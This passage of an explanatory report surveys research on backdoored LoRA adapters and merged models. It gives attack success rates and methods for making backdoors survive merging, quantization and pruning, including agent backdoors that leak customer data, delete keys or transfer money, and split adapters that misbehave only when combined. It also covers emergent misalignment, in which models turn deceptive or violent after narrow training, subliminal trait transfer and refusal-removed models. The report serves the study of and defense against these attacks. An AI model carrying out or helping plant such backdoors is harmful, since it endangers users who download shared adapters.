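
| Adapter's job | Original task score | Backdoored task score | Attack success rate | False trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether answers are safe | 93.1% | 95.4% | 82.4% | 6.8% |
| General chat | 0.830 | 0.816 | 78.2% | 34.5% |
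| Masking personal information | 95.7% | 96.3% | 76.6% | 18.2% |
| Medical advice | 0.649 | 0.643 | 67.1% | 33.8% |
| Writing database queries | 93.6% | 93.1% | 94.5% | 25.8% |
| Russian satirical news | 2.33 | 2.17 | 94.0% | 13.8% |

The task scores use different scales, and for the Russian adapter a lower score is better. Every backdoored adapter scored close to its original, and three did slightly better.

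The false triggers are a more serious problem for an attacker. The medical backdoor, which recommended a particular brand of medicine, activated on about a third of the test questions unrelated to its trigger. If those questions resembled what real users ask, someone who asked ten would see the brand about three times. This adapter does its job, but its backdoor is not well hidden. The safety judge is more worrying because its backdoor made it label harmful content as safe with a false trigger rate of only 6.8%. The clean adapter made the same mistake at a rate of 4.7%, which is not far below.

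A more aggressive blend raised the attack success rate to 86–96% on the first four adapters, but the false trigger rate rose to as much as 75%. Chen and colleagues also tried a version of Dong and colleagues' fusion attack, which succeeded on only 21% of triggered inputs for the medical adapter and 31% for the one that masks personal information. The two teams used different adapters and triggers, so the results don't contradict each other. But an attacker can't assume that a method that works nearly 100% of the time in one paper will work as well on another adapter.

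The four main adapters are for models with about 7 billion weights. Chen and colleagues did not test ranks as high as 256 or 512, which some adapters use, and warn that their method might not work at those ranks.

### Image adapters

Lyu and colleagues made adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL 1.0, two older image generators that remain popular on Civitai. In their main test, the adapter's advertised job was to draw cars. If the prompt put a certain everyday adjective before "car", the adapter was supposed to draw a cat, dog or plane instead. The attacker needed a small set of images, 30% of them poisoned.

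With ordinary training on this mixture, the backdoor worked on only 5.4% of triggered prompts for Stable Diffusion and 4.9% for SDXL. The text encoder, the part of the generator that turns a prompt into numbers, represents a car with and without the adjective in nearly the same way, so the ordinary and poisoned examples pulled the adapter's weights in opposite directions. Lyu and colleagues argue that low rank makes this worse, because a low-rank correction is better at making broad, smooth changes than at separating two similar inputs.

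MasqLoRA solves this by training the text encoder to treat the trigger phrase almost as a synonym for the attacker's subject. The image generator then receives something close to a request for a cat, which it can already draw. This raised the success rate to 99.8% for Stable Diffusion and 99.6% for SDXL, averaged over the three subjects, with 5,000 triggered images for each.

The Stable Diffusion comparison is slightly unfair because the MasqLoRA adapter had 28 million weights and the ordinarily trained one had 15 million. But for SDXL the adapters had 210 million and 180 million weights, and the gap in success was just as wide, so size is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap.

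The backdoored adapters still produced good images of cars. A standard score for how closely an image matches its prompt was 31.4, compared with 32.4 for a clean adapter, on Stable Diffusion, and 32.0 compared with 32.6 on SDXL. In backdoored adapters for six art styles, the trigger produced nudity, gore or other objectionable content 75% to 88% of the time.

A user who asks for a car and gets a cat will notice, so this backdoor would not stay secret for long in a popular adapter. A smaller change, such as a logo on the car, might go unnoticed for longer, but Lyu and colleagues did not test one. They also did not test newer image generators.

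### Small models and artificial triggers

One objection to this research is that it uses small, often old models and triggers that the researchers picked for convenience. Some recent work still uses small models. *LoRA-Patch* (November 2026), a defense study, demonstrates its central idea with five backdoored adapters for Llama-3.1-8B. The objection matters somewhat for a company that adapts a very large model, but less for the hubs, because several of the base models with the most adapters have 7 or 8 billion weights.

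There is also evidence from larger models, although it comes from full fine-tuning and not from adapters. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, trained agents to handle customer requests for a simulated shop, with 5% of the training examples poisoned. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to send the customer's personal details to the attacker. They repeated the experiment with four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5:

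| Model size (weights) | Tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 33.0% | 47.0% |
| 7 billion | 35.4% | 99.7% |
| 14 billion | 41.3% | 99.7% |
| 32 billion | 52.3% | 99.7% |

The larger models did the job better but were no safer. Before fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model completed 22.6% of the tasks, so someone who switched to the backdoored version would see a clear improvement. The backdoored version also performed about as well as models trained on clean data.

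The agents remained useful partly because stealing the data took a single extra action, after which they could carry on with the task. When Boisvert and colleagues instead trained a web-browsing agent to go to the attacker's site, the attack worked 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks. A backdoor is easier to combine with good performance if the harmful behavior doesn't interfere with the task, as when a model inserts a brand name into an otherwise helpful answer.

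The same team tested whether artificial triggers make the attack look easier than it is. In their experiment, a more natural trigger made the attack easier. With 5% of the examples poisoned, a trigger written in ordinary language had a 98.2% success rate on a web agent, compared with only 8.4% for a random-looking string of the same length. Natural wording doesn't always help, as the failed image adapters showed. The model also has to tell the trigger apart from inputs that call for the normal response.

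Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested backdoors in Qwen3-8B agents, using both adapters and full fine-tuning. The triggers could occur in ordinary use and included the user's city, a range of network addresses, the language of the request and a formal tone. The harmful actions included deleting security keys, transferring money and emailing an outsider. The backdoors worked on nearly 100% of triggered inputs and almost never activated without the trigger.

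Keeping the agent useful was harder than installing the backdoor. With six of the more aggressive adapter training settings, the backdoor worked every time, but the agent completed only 0% to 8% of ordinary tasks. The original model completed 50% to 69%, depending on the kind of task. Training that was too gentle sometimes failed to install the backdoor. Full fine-tuning also ruined some agents. A competent attacker could find a workable setting by testing the agent on ordinary tasks, as an honest developer would, but a careless one might upload an adapter that performs too poorly for anyone to keep.

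These agents were also easier to catch than a real attacker's would be. To simplify scoring, Huang and colleagues trained them to announce, before acting, that they had detected a trigger, so anyone reading the logs would have seen the announcement. An attacker would leave it out, and it's unclear whether that would make the backdoor harder to install.

Other studies, including *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), continue to find that ordinary data poisoning works on adapters. But the largest model given a backdoored adapter in any of these experiments is still the 33-billion-weight model from 2023 that Dong and colleagues used. None of the teams tested an open model with hundreds of billions of weights. The attack would probably work there too, since Boisvert and colleagues found that size gave no protection in models of up to 32 billion weights, and Dong and colleagues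 found the smallest LLaMA harder to attack than the larger ones.

It is less clear whether an adapter could hide subtler harm. Nearly all these backdoors produce something easy to count, such as a brand name, a link or a forbidden command. An attacker might instead want code with a different plausible flaw each time, or medical advice that is slightly wrong in ways that depend on the patient. The adapter would then have to learn a second skill rather than a fixed response, and these experiments don't show how well it would still do its advertised job.

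## Does a hidden behavior survive when adapters are merged?

A backdoor can survive a merge. In the experiments described here, the attack success rate after merging ranges from below 1% to nearly 100%, depending mainly on how much of the backdoored adapter's weight changes the merge keeps and whether the attacker prepared for merging.

### How merging dilutes an adapter

Suppose two adapters modify the same weight matrix, W. Leaving out the scaling constants, one would add the correction B₁A₁ and the other would add B₂A₂. Someone who averages them gets

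W′ = W + ½B₁A₁ + ½B₂A₂

Averaging two adapters halves the change each would have made alone, and averaging n adapters reduces it to 1/n. Task Arithmetic multiplies every adapter's change by a common factor, which need not depend on n. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024), a study of backdoors in merged image classifiers, gives 0.3 as the factor's standard value.

Repeated averaging dilutes an adapter further. If one person averages a backdoored model with a clean one and uploads the result, and someone else averages that with another clean model, the backdoor's share falls from a half to a quarter. After k rounds, the share is 1/2ᵏ, a pattern biologists call blending inheritance.

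A user can add every correction at full strength instead of diluting it, but that tends to damage the model. In tests by Aharon and colleagues, the full-strength merge that lowered the math score also lowered the score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, by 18.3 points, while a half-strength merge did no measurable harm. People who merge to improve quality therefore have a reason to dilute the corrections, even if they don't know about backdoors.

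Some merging software adds the thin matrices instead of the finished corrections, which gives a different result:

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

The last two terms, called cross terms, were in neither adapter. Each one makes one adapter's changes in response to the other adapter's patterns. For example, with single numbers in place of matrices, if one adapter is 2 × 3 and the other is 4 × 5, the corrections add up to 26, but (2 + 4) × (3 + 5) is 48. Averaging the thin matrices instead of summing them halves both factors, which leaves each original correction at a quarter of its strength.

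In *LoRATK*, Liu and colleagues avoided cross terms by concatenating the adapters' thin matrices, an option in Hugging Face's software. The product is then exactly B₁A₁ + B₂A₂, and the merged adapter's rank is the sum of the two original ranks.

### Why half the change need not mean half the behavior

A language model gives every possible next word a score, and the word with the highest score is the most likely to appear. A backdoor raises the score of the attacker's word when the trigger is present. If it raises that score far above the ordinary word's, merging can shrink the increase considerably and still leave the attacker's word with the highest score.

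For example, suppose the ordinary word starts 3 points ahead on a triggered input, and the backdoor at full strength raises the attacker's word by 10. At strength c, the attacker's word leads by 10c − 3. If these are the only two plausible words, its probability is

1 / (1 + e^−(10c − 3))

| Strength of the backdoor | Lead of the attacker's word | Probability of the attacker's word |
|---|---|---|
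| Full | 7 | 99.9% |
| 1/2 | 2 | 88% |
| 3/10 | 0 | 50% |
| 1/4 | −0.5 | 38% |
| 1/8 | −1.75 | 15% |

The numbers are invented, and in a real model the lead doesn't change exactly in proportion to the weights. But they show how a backdoor could survive one round of averaging almost intact and then fade over the next two. A backdoor that raised the attacker's word by only 5 points would already lose at half strength.

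When Liu and colleagues halved the strength of both adapters on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one backdoor's success rate fell from 91% to 67% and a weaker one's fell from 45% to 34%, a drop of less than half in each case. Going well above full strength damaged the whole model, lowering both the stronger backdoor's success rate and the score on ordinary tasks.

Zhang and colleagues observed the threshold directly in image classifiers, which represent each picture as a point in a space and label it by the region the point falls in. At full strength, the backdoor put pictures with the trigger in the region for the attacker's chosen label. As the researchers reduced the backdoor's strength, the points moved back toward where they would have been without it, and left that region along the way. After merging, the success rates of two standard backdoors fell from nearly 100% to below 20%.

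The backdoors failed because the merge scaled down the weight changes that carried them. The clean models' weight changes did little to cancel the backdoors, because changes for different tasks were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.042 (1 would mean the same direction). A merge that adds every change at full strength would therefore offer much less protection.

### One backdoor for many adapters

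The most thorough test on language models is *LoRATK*, published at EMNLP in November 2025. Liu and colleagues trained adapters that contained only a backdoor, then merged them with adapters trained for a useful task. They tried three backdoor behaviors: complying with harmful requests, insulting the user and refusing to answer. They also varied which of the model's matrices each adapter modified.

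A plain merge, in which both adapters modified the same matrices, kept an average attack success rate of 55% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When the researchers confined the backdoor to the feed-forward matrices, the rate was 96%. The merged adapter still answered about 85% of commonsense questions correctly, compared with 87.5% for the clean adapter and 70% for the base model alone. Results on other tasks and on a Mistral model were less even:

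| Model and task | Clean adapter's task score | Plain merge: task score | Plain merge: attack success | Feed-forward merge: task score | Feed-forward merge: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, commonsense | 87.5% | 85.9% | 55.3% | 84.8% | 95.8% |
| Llama, medical | 65.0% | 60.2% | 84.8% | 62.7% | 98.0% |
| Llama, coding | 43.7% | 18.6% | 96.4% | 34.9% | 99.6% |
| Mistral, commonsense | 86.2% | 75.2% | 68.7% | 84.4% | 83.0% |
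| Mistral, medical | 60.0% | 21.6% | 98.7% | 53.3% | 98.7% |
| Mistral, coding | 34.3% | 3.0% | 96.3% | 19.7% | 98.5% |

In the coding experiments, the backdoor survived merging better than the coding skill did. The feed-forward merge scored a fifth lower than the clean adapter on Llama and more than two fifths lower on Mistral, and the plain merge on Mistral could hardly code at all, so few users would keep or share the result. The Llama and Mistral results aren't strictly comparable because the researchers inserted the triggers differently. They also ran each experiment only once.

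The plain merge's success rate, 55% on average, also varied widely by behavior. When both adapters modified the query and value matrices, a common choice that affects only the attention part of the model, the merged model complied with harmful requests 100% of the time. But it insulted the user in only 11% of triggered cases and refused to answer in 14.5%. Confining the backdoor to the feed-forward matrices raised the insult rate to 93.5% and the refusal rate to 96%.

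The compliance figure may be weak evidence about merging. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports a repeat of the feed-forward experiment on two smaller models. The Llama model, with 3 billion weights, refused at most 2% of harmful requests even before the merge, so its apparent attack success rate of 95% is almost uninformative. The Qwen model, with 4 billion weights, is a better test because it refused 98% to 99% of the requests before the merge. Afterwards it refused 9% to 10%, and its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about one point. If the larger Llama model also refused few harmful requests before merging, *LoRATK*'s results for insults and refusals are more informative than its compliance figure. Those results suggest that an unprepared backdoor often fades in a plain merge, and that one confined to the feed-forward matrices usually doesn't.

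The feed-forward merge works so well because many useful adapters modify only attention matrices. If the backdoor modifies only feed-forward matrices, the two adapters have no matrix in common, so nothing is averaged, no cross terms appear, and both corrections keep their full strength. The backdoor also seems to depend on feed-forward matrices. When Liu and colleagues removed the feed-forward part of an adapter that modified all of the matrices, the success rate fell from 100% to zero. Removing any other part left it at 100%. In the earlier brand-name test, however, the same removal only weakened the math adapter's backdoor.

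This separation is less common among adapters for newer models. Of the 1,836 LoRA adapters for Llama-2-7B, 1,299 modified only the query and value matrices. Of the 796 for Llama-3.1-8B, 558 also modified feed-forward matrices. The backdoor still worked 95% of the time when merged with this broader kind of adapter, so it doesn't strictly need separate matrices. However, the researchers had to adjust the balance between the two adapters.

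An attacker could therefore train one backdoor adapter and merge it with any number of popular ones using simple arithmetic. The alternatives Liu and colleagues tried were slower or worse. Training a new adapter on a mixture of task data and poisoned examples gave 87.4% accuracy and a 99.7% success rate, but the attacker would have to repeat the training for every skill. Training a finished adapter further on the backdoor alone reduced its average commonsense score on Llama to 41%. With some backdoors the score fell below 10%, presumably because the model had begun to insult or refuse all users.

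Easy copying matters for role-play because users want adapters for many characters. The team merged a backdoor with an adapter that imitates Sheldon Cooper from *The Big Bang Theory*. The role-play score fell from 26.8 to 26.2, and the backdoor worked 96% of the time. A variant of the method also kept a success rate of about 97% on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. These are laboratory results, and nobody has reported finding such a family of adapters on a hub.

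### Merges of many models

In the image experiments, an attacker contributes one model without knowing which others it will be merged with. Zhang and colleagues designed a trigger that pushes even a clean model's prediction toward the attacker's label. The planted weights then had to contribute less to the prediction, so the backdoor could still work when merging scaled them down by a small coefficient. It succeeded more than 90% of the time after merging. It could also affect a task from someone else's model, such as reading road signs, when the attacker's own model had been trained on unrelated pictures.

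Those backdoors used full fine-tuning. In *LoBAM*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) repeated the *BadMerging* attack with LoRA, merging one malicious model with five honest ones. The attack worked about 98% of the time with full fine-tuning, but only 30% to 59% of the time with LoRA, depending on the rank. LoRA had changed the weights far less. One malicious model was at a distance of 129 from the original after full fine-tuning and about 5 after LoRA. This fits the idea of a threshold, since merging can more easily dilute a smaller change below it.

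Yin and colleagues then strengthened the part of the weight change specific to the attack. Across three task combinations and three common ways of merging, the success rate rose to between 95% and 100%. Standard backdoors not designed for merging never exceeded 4% in the same tests. With eight models merged instead of two, the strengthened backdoor still worked at least 92% of the time. A fourth merging method, AdaMerging, which chooses a separate coefficient for each layer, lowered the rate to between 71% and 90%.

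It is unclear how much of this applies to language models, because an image classifier only has to choose one label from a fixed list, while a language model may have to write a whole command correctly. Strengthening the attack also makes the weight change several times larger than a normal LoRA's. The benign models in the main experiments were fully fine-tuned, so a large change looked ordinary, but it might stand out among adapters on a hub.

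*Merge Hijacking* (2025) presents an attack built for merged language models and reports that it works across several models, tasks and merging methods, including merges with real public models. So an attacker who plans for merging can often overcome the dilution in language models as well.

Backdoors in image adapters weaken less when the adapters are loaded together without averaging. When Lyu and colleagues loaded four adapters together on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the success rate of their backdoor that swapped one object for another fell from 99.8% to 91.6%, and the rate for the one that changed the art style fell from 81.4% to 65.5%. Ordinary images also matched their prompts less closely, with scores dropping from 31.2 to 27.3 in the object test and from 30.6 to 23.4 in the style test, so a user might give up on the combination before the backdoor disappeared.

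### Can merging remove a backdoor?

Researchers have proposed merging as a defense because it dilutes backdoors that weren't designed to survive it. *Merge Hijacking* cites a 2024 proposal by Arora and colleagues to merge a suspect model with clean ones. This should work reasonably well if the attacker didn't plan for merging, but poorly otherwise.

Liu and colleagues tested a version of the idea by merging an adapter that already contained a useful skill and a backdoor with a "safety adapter" that another team had trained to make models less toxic. The infected adapter had 60% of the weight and the safety adapter 40%. The backdoor's success rate fell from 99.6% to 90.6% for the medical adapter, and only to 98.5% for the coding adapter. The safety adapter was never intended to remove backdoors. The experiment is also a rare test of a second round of merging, which the backdoor survived.

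A more targeted defense is to subtract the backdoor. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) treats a backdoor as a direction in weight space that can be added to a model or subtracted from it. Subtraction weakened backdoors, but attackers can use the same arithmetic to combine several backdoor directions, which produced a stronger attack that survived merging better. The defense also requires a good estimate of the backdoor's direction, which is hard to get for a backdoor nobody has seen.

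### Behaviors that appear only in combination

The backdoors described so far were each present in one adapter before the merge. *LoRango* (September 2026), a paper on image generators, splits a hidden behavior between two adapters. Each adapter has its advertised effect, such as adding a style or a subject. Loading both triggers the hidden behavior without any trigger in the prompt, and the generator produces something the user didn't ask for.

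One adapter adds a faint signal to the numbers that pass through the generator. The other contains two responses that almost cancel. The signal changes one response more than the other, so they no longer cancel, and the remainder redirects the image. The two adapters can do this together, though neither does it alone, because some of the model's layers multiply one set of numbers by another. It couldn't happen if the model simply added up the adapters' effects.

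| What the user loads | Behavior appears, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Behavior appears, SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Signal adapter alone | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| Response adapter alone | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| Both | 97.9% | 98.7% |

Each figure comes from 3,000 images classified by Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a set of four such pairs, adapters from different pairs set off the behavior only 0.5% of the time. With four unrelated adapters also loaded, matched pairs still set off the behavior 87% to 99% of the time. The behavior also appeared in two newer generators, SD3 and FLUX, though with only 20 images for each condition.

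Testing files one at a time would miss this attack almost completely, and testing combinations quickly becomes impractical. The 1,836 LoRA adapters for Llama-2-7B form about 1.7 million pairs and a billion groups of three. A hub could still test combinations that people often use or that an uploader recommends. These would be a good place to start because the attacker has to persuade users to load both files, and the obvious way to do that is to publish them as a matching set.

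Averaging would probably weaken such a pair of adapters more than it weakens an ordinary backdoor. The effect depends on the strength of the signal multiplied by the sensitivity of the response, so halving both would leave at most about a quarter of the effect. *LoRango*'s main tests load both adapters at the fixed strengths the attacker intended.

Language models have the same weakness. According to *LoRango*, Ding's *Colluding LoRA* (2026) showed that adapters that look harmless separately can suppress a language model's refusals when combined. *From Purity to Peril* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) created a backdoor that arises only when harmless-looking models are merged, and called for security checks at every stage of merging. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) hid components in models that behaved safely alone but became severely misaligned after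 a merge. In these cases merging creates the problem, so clean test results for all the original models are weak evidence that the merged model is safe.

### Further fine-tuning, pruning and quantizing

People also fine-tune and compress the models they download. Ordinary fine-tuning should leave most backdoors intact, for the same reason that poisoned examples still work when an attacker mixes them with ordinary ones.

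*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports a test on RoBERTa-base, a small and fairly old language model. The researchers started with a base model that already had one of two backdoors and trained new adapters on it, using clean examples of film reviews or news stories. The adapters reached 91% to 94% accuracy on their tasks, and the backdoor still worked on 99.7% to 100% of triggered inputs. A defense applied during fine-tuning was unreliable with LoRA, leaving the backdoor's success rate anywhere from 10% to 100% depending on the backdoor and the task.

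Some evidence also comes from larger language models. One of the trigger types in *LoRATK* comes from Hubinger and colleagues' *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which backdoors persisted through safety training. The *Merge Hijacking* backdoor also survived fine-pruning, a defense that removes little-used parts of a network and then briefly trains it on clean data.

Pruning alone can make a backdoored model less safe. In another test from the same survey, a method called Antidote removed weights it had identified as harmful from five small backdoored models. The attack success rate fell from 84% to 44% in one model. In another it rose from 64% to 98% because the pruning had destroyed the model's ability to refuse harmful requests, with or without the trigger. The other three showed little or no improvement.

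Quantizing a model to 4 bits can preserve an adapter's effect, and the arithmetic is more informative on this point than the experiments. Each weight is rounded to one of 16 levels, and an adapter's change to a single weight is often much smaller than the gap between two levels, but these changes add up across many weights. Suppose an adapter raises each of the 4,096 weights in a row by 5% of a gap. Most of them round to the same level as before, but about one in twenty, or 205 weights, were close enough to the border to move up a whole level. Their combined change of 205 gaps is about the same as the total change without rounding. The rounding errors go in both directions and mostly cancel, typically leaving a total error of about 18 gaps if the inputs to these weights are equal.

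A quantized model should therefore keep most of its backdoors for the same reason it keeps most of its skills. A backdoor that merging had already weakened to near its threshold might or might not survive. The survey's tests of EmbedX, another backdoor attack, offer indirect support. EmbedX uses QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of a quantized base model, and the backdoor worked every time on three models with 1 to 4 billion weights. But the attacker's task is easier in this setup than when someone else quantizes the finished merge, because training on a quantized model can compensate for the rounding.

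| Operation | Did the behavior survive? | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Plain merge of two language-model adapters | Partly: 55% on average for Llama on commonsense tasks, with large differences between behaviors | Liu and colleagues |
| Merge with the backdoor confined to feed-forward matrices | Mostly: 83% to nearly 100%, but with a large loss of coding skill | Liu and colleagues |
| Second merge, with a safety adapter | Yes: 91% and 98% | Liu and colleagues |
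| Merge of image classifiers, standard backdoor | No: below 20%, or below 4% with LoRA | Zhang and colleagues; Yin and colleagues |
| Merge of image classifiers, backdoor designed for merging | Yes: above 90%, or 71% to 100% with strengthened LoRA | Zhang and colleagues; Yin and colleagues |
| Merge of language models, backdoor designed for merging | Yes | *Merge Hijacking* |
| Subtracting the backdoor's direction | Weakened | *Backdoor Vectors* |
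| Stacking four image adapters | Mostly: 92% for objects, 66% for styles | Lyu and colleagues |
| Loading a matched pair with four other adapters | Yes: 87% to 99% | *LoRango* |
| Training a new adapter on a backdoored base model | Yes: 99.7% to 100%, on a small model | *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* |
| Pruning | Usually: fell substantially in one model out of five | *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* |
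| Quantizing a finished merge | Probably, judging by the arithmetic | No direct test among these studies |

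## Can an adapter spread a misaligned disposition that has no trigger?

In the laboratory, an adapter can spread a misaligned disposition that has no trigger. It can pick up the disposition from narrow training data or from text that another model wrote, even if its maker intends no harm. One kind is already spreading on the hubs, where some uploaders deliberately remove a model's tendency to refuse requests and say so on the model's page.

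### Broad misconduct from narrow training

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The model also began giving harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists some of them: the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and argued for eradicating humanity. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment because the training data contained no such answers.

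Most of the model's answers were still normal. Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that 20% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned on eight questions the original team had picked because they gave interesting results, but only 6% were misaligned on 48 questions chosen in advance. For an open coding model with 32 billion weights, the original rate was 4.7%. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) repeated that experiment and got 6.6%.

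Turner and colleagues (2025) then produced the effect with a single adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible rank. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, such an adapter has 8,192 numbers. They trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, which produce the effect better than insecure code does. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on these three kinds of advice gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 27%, 35% and 27% of the time, respectively.

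Researchers disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects. One explanation is that the base model can already imitate an untrustworthy character, and fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens that character. The success of rank-1 adapters fits this explanation, because a rank-1 correction can add only one pattern, in varying amounts, to a matrix's output. That leaves little room for a long list of medical falsehoods but may be enough for a general tendency.

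In the newest tests, the effect varied greatly between models. Schreiber and Goldstein trained rank-32 adapters on insecure code for 12 open models, twice for each model. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned both times. In one test, models completed a sentence about what they would do if someone betrayed their trust. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship when trained on secure code, and about threatening the person with a gun when trained on insecure code.

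In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task before misalignment appeared. Stopping the training at that point avoided it. An uploader who keeps training after the task score has leveled off therefore risks misalignment for little improvement on the task.

Domingues and colleagues trained 104 adapters, one for each combination of eight open models and 13 datasets. They measured eight kinds of misconduct on subjects outside the training data, and expressed each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse:

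shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives in 50% of tests before training and 71% afterwards, for example, the shift is 0.42.

| Model | Average shift, all eight behaviors | Shift in deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 |
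| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Adapters trained on the same prompts with good answers caused almost no shift, so the bad answers caused it, not fine-tuning in general. Ministral's score may partly reflect ordinary errors, because the model also lost almost seven points on tests of general ability.

Small models were not safer here, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect mainly in very large ones. The choice of training data explains part of the difference. They cite a study by Chua and colleagues in which Qwen3-32B showed no misalignment after training on insecure code, but a misalignment rate of about 42% after training on bad medical advice. However, Schreiber and Goldstein found an even stronger link with size when they used medical data themselves, so the data doesn't explain the whole difference. The two teams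 also measured misalignment differently. The result matters for the hubs because hobbyists can run models with 4 to 14 billion weights at home, and these models are clearly susceptible to some kinds of data.

The two newest models shifted least, but this doesn't show that new models are immune. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the adapters changed the attention matrices in only 16 of its 64 layers, which may be why they had so little effect on it. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination only once.

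A later user may not be able to fix a misaligned adapter by fine-tuning it on a little good data. In Rao, Gong and colleagues' *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), 40 examples of sound financial advice seemed to realign the model, which stayed well behaved even when the researchers trained it on bad advice again. But the sound answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the model a second time.

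### Traits that pass through training data

A disposition can also move between models without anyone copying or merging weights. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered this and named it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a second model, the student, on the rest. The student becomes more likely to choose a cat when asked for its favorite animal.

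This probably happens because the teacher's preference slightly changes which numbers it writes. Training adjusts the student's weights so that it writes similar numbers. If the student started from the same weights as the teacher, this adjustment also tends to reproduce the preference. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the two models need the same internal links between preferences and numbers, and that separately trained models would rarely develop the same ones.

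Cloud and colleagues also transferred misalignment, which is harmful, unlike a fondness for cats. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that backdoors and skills transfer too. In one experiment, a teacher model that was very good at counting letters answered ordinary, unrelated instructions. A student trained on those answers became 16.8 points more accurate at counting letters, while a student trained on the unmodified model's answers didn't improve.

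The same experiment failed when the student was a different model, Nvidia's Nemotron. It scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no transfer of animal preferences between Qwen and OLMo, another open model, in either direction.

A shared base model is a great help but not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of trials, mostly on models with only 160 million weights, and counted how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control:

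| Relation between teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different design (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between different models did occur, but it was usually weak. Ordinary prose may transmit more than numbers do. Tang and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which preferences passed between model families through text that researchers had filtered to remove any mention of those preferences.

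Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning fragile. In their tests it was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and vanished with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One Qwen student model mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and 13% with an empty one. Tang and colleagues did get transfer with full fine-tuning on their small models, so the effect isn't limited to LoRA. But both teams found it with LoRA, which most adapters on the hubs use.

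An adapter could therefore pick up a bad disposition if its author trained it on answers from a popular fine-tuned model with the same base. The adapter's page would name the base model but would not have to mention the model that wrote the answers. Chen and colleagues found that few authors publish all their training data, so users could seldom check where the answers came from. Nobody in these studies traced such a case on a hub.

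### Models with their refusals removed

Some uploaders deliberately change a model's disposition and advertise the result as "uncensored" or "abliterated". In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a model's refusals depend largely on one direction in its internal activity, which is a pattern across many of the numbers it computes. Without that pattern, the model complies with most requests it would otherwise refuse.

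Stokel-Walker's July 2026 count of more than 6,500 such models on Hugging Face covers only those whose labels identify them. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a census of uploads from January 2024 to early March 2026, used a wider search and had GPT-5 classify the results. It found 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies and 547 merges. Producers published about 89 originals a month before a tool called Heretic automated the work in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards.

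This is the clearest real case of a disposition spreading through reuse. Most of the people who compress these models did not make them, and others have made about 1,800 compressed copies of one producer's 192 originals. However, the models spread largely because their label advertises the trait people want, and a hidden disposition would have to conceal that trait. Some uploads with the label have also contained malware, which is a separate danger.

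People disagree about how harmful uncensored models are. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals "turns a model into an answering machine" and does nothing else. Uncensored models differ from models with emergent misalignment, which may give dangerous advice to someone who asked an innocent question. An uncensored model should give that person an ordinary answer, and it becomes dangerous mainly when its user wants something harmful.

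Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, is more worried about those users and calls the collection "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thinks offering the finished models to everyone is different. Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn".

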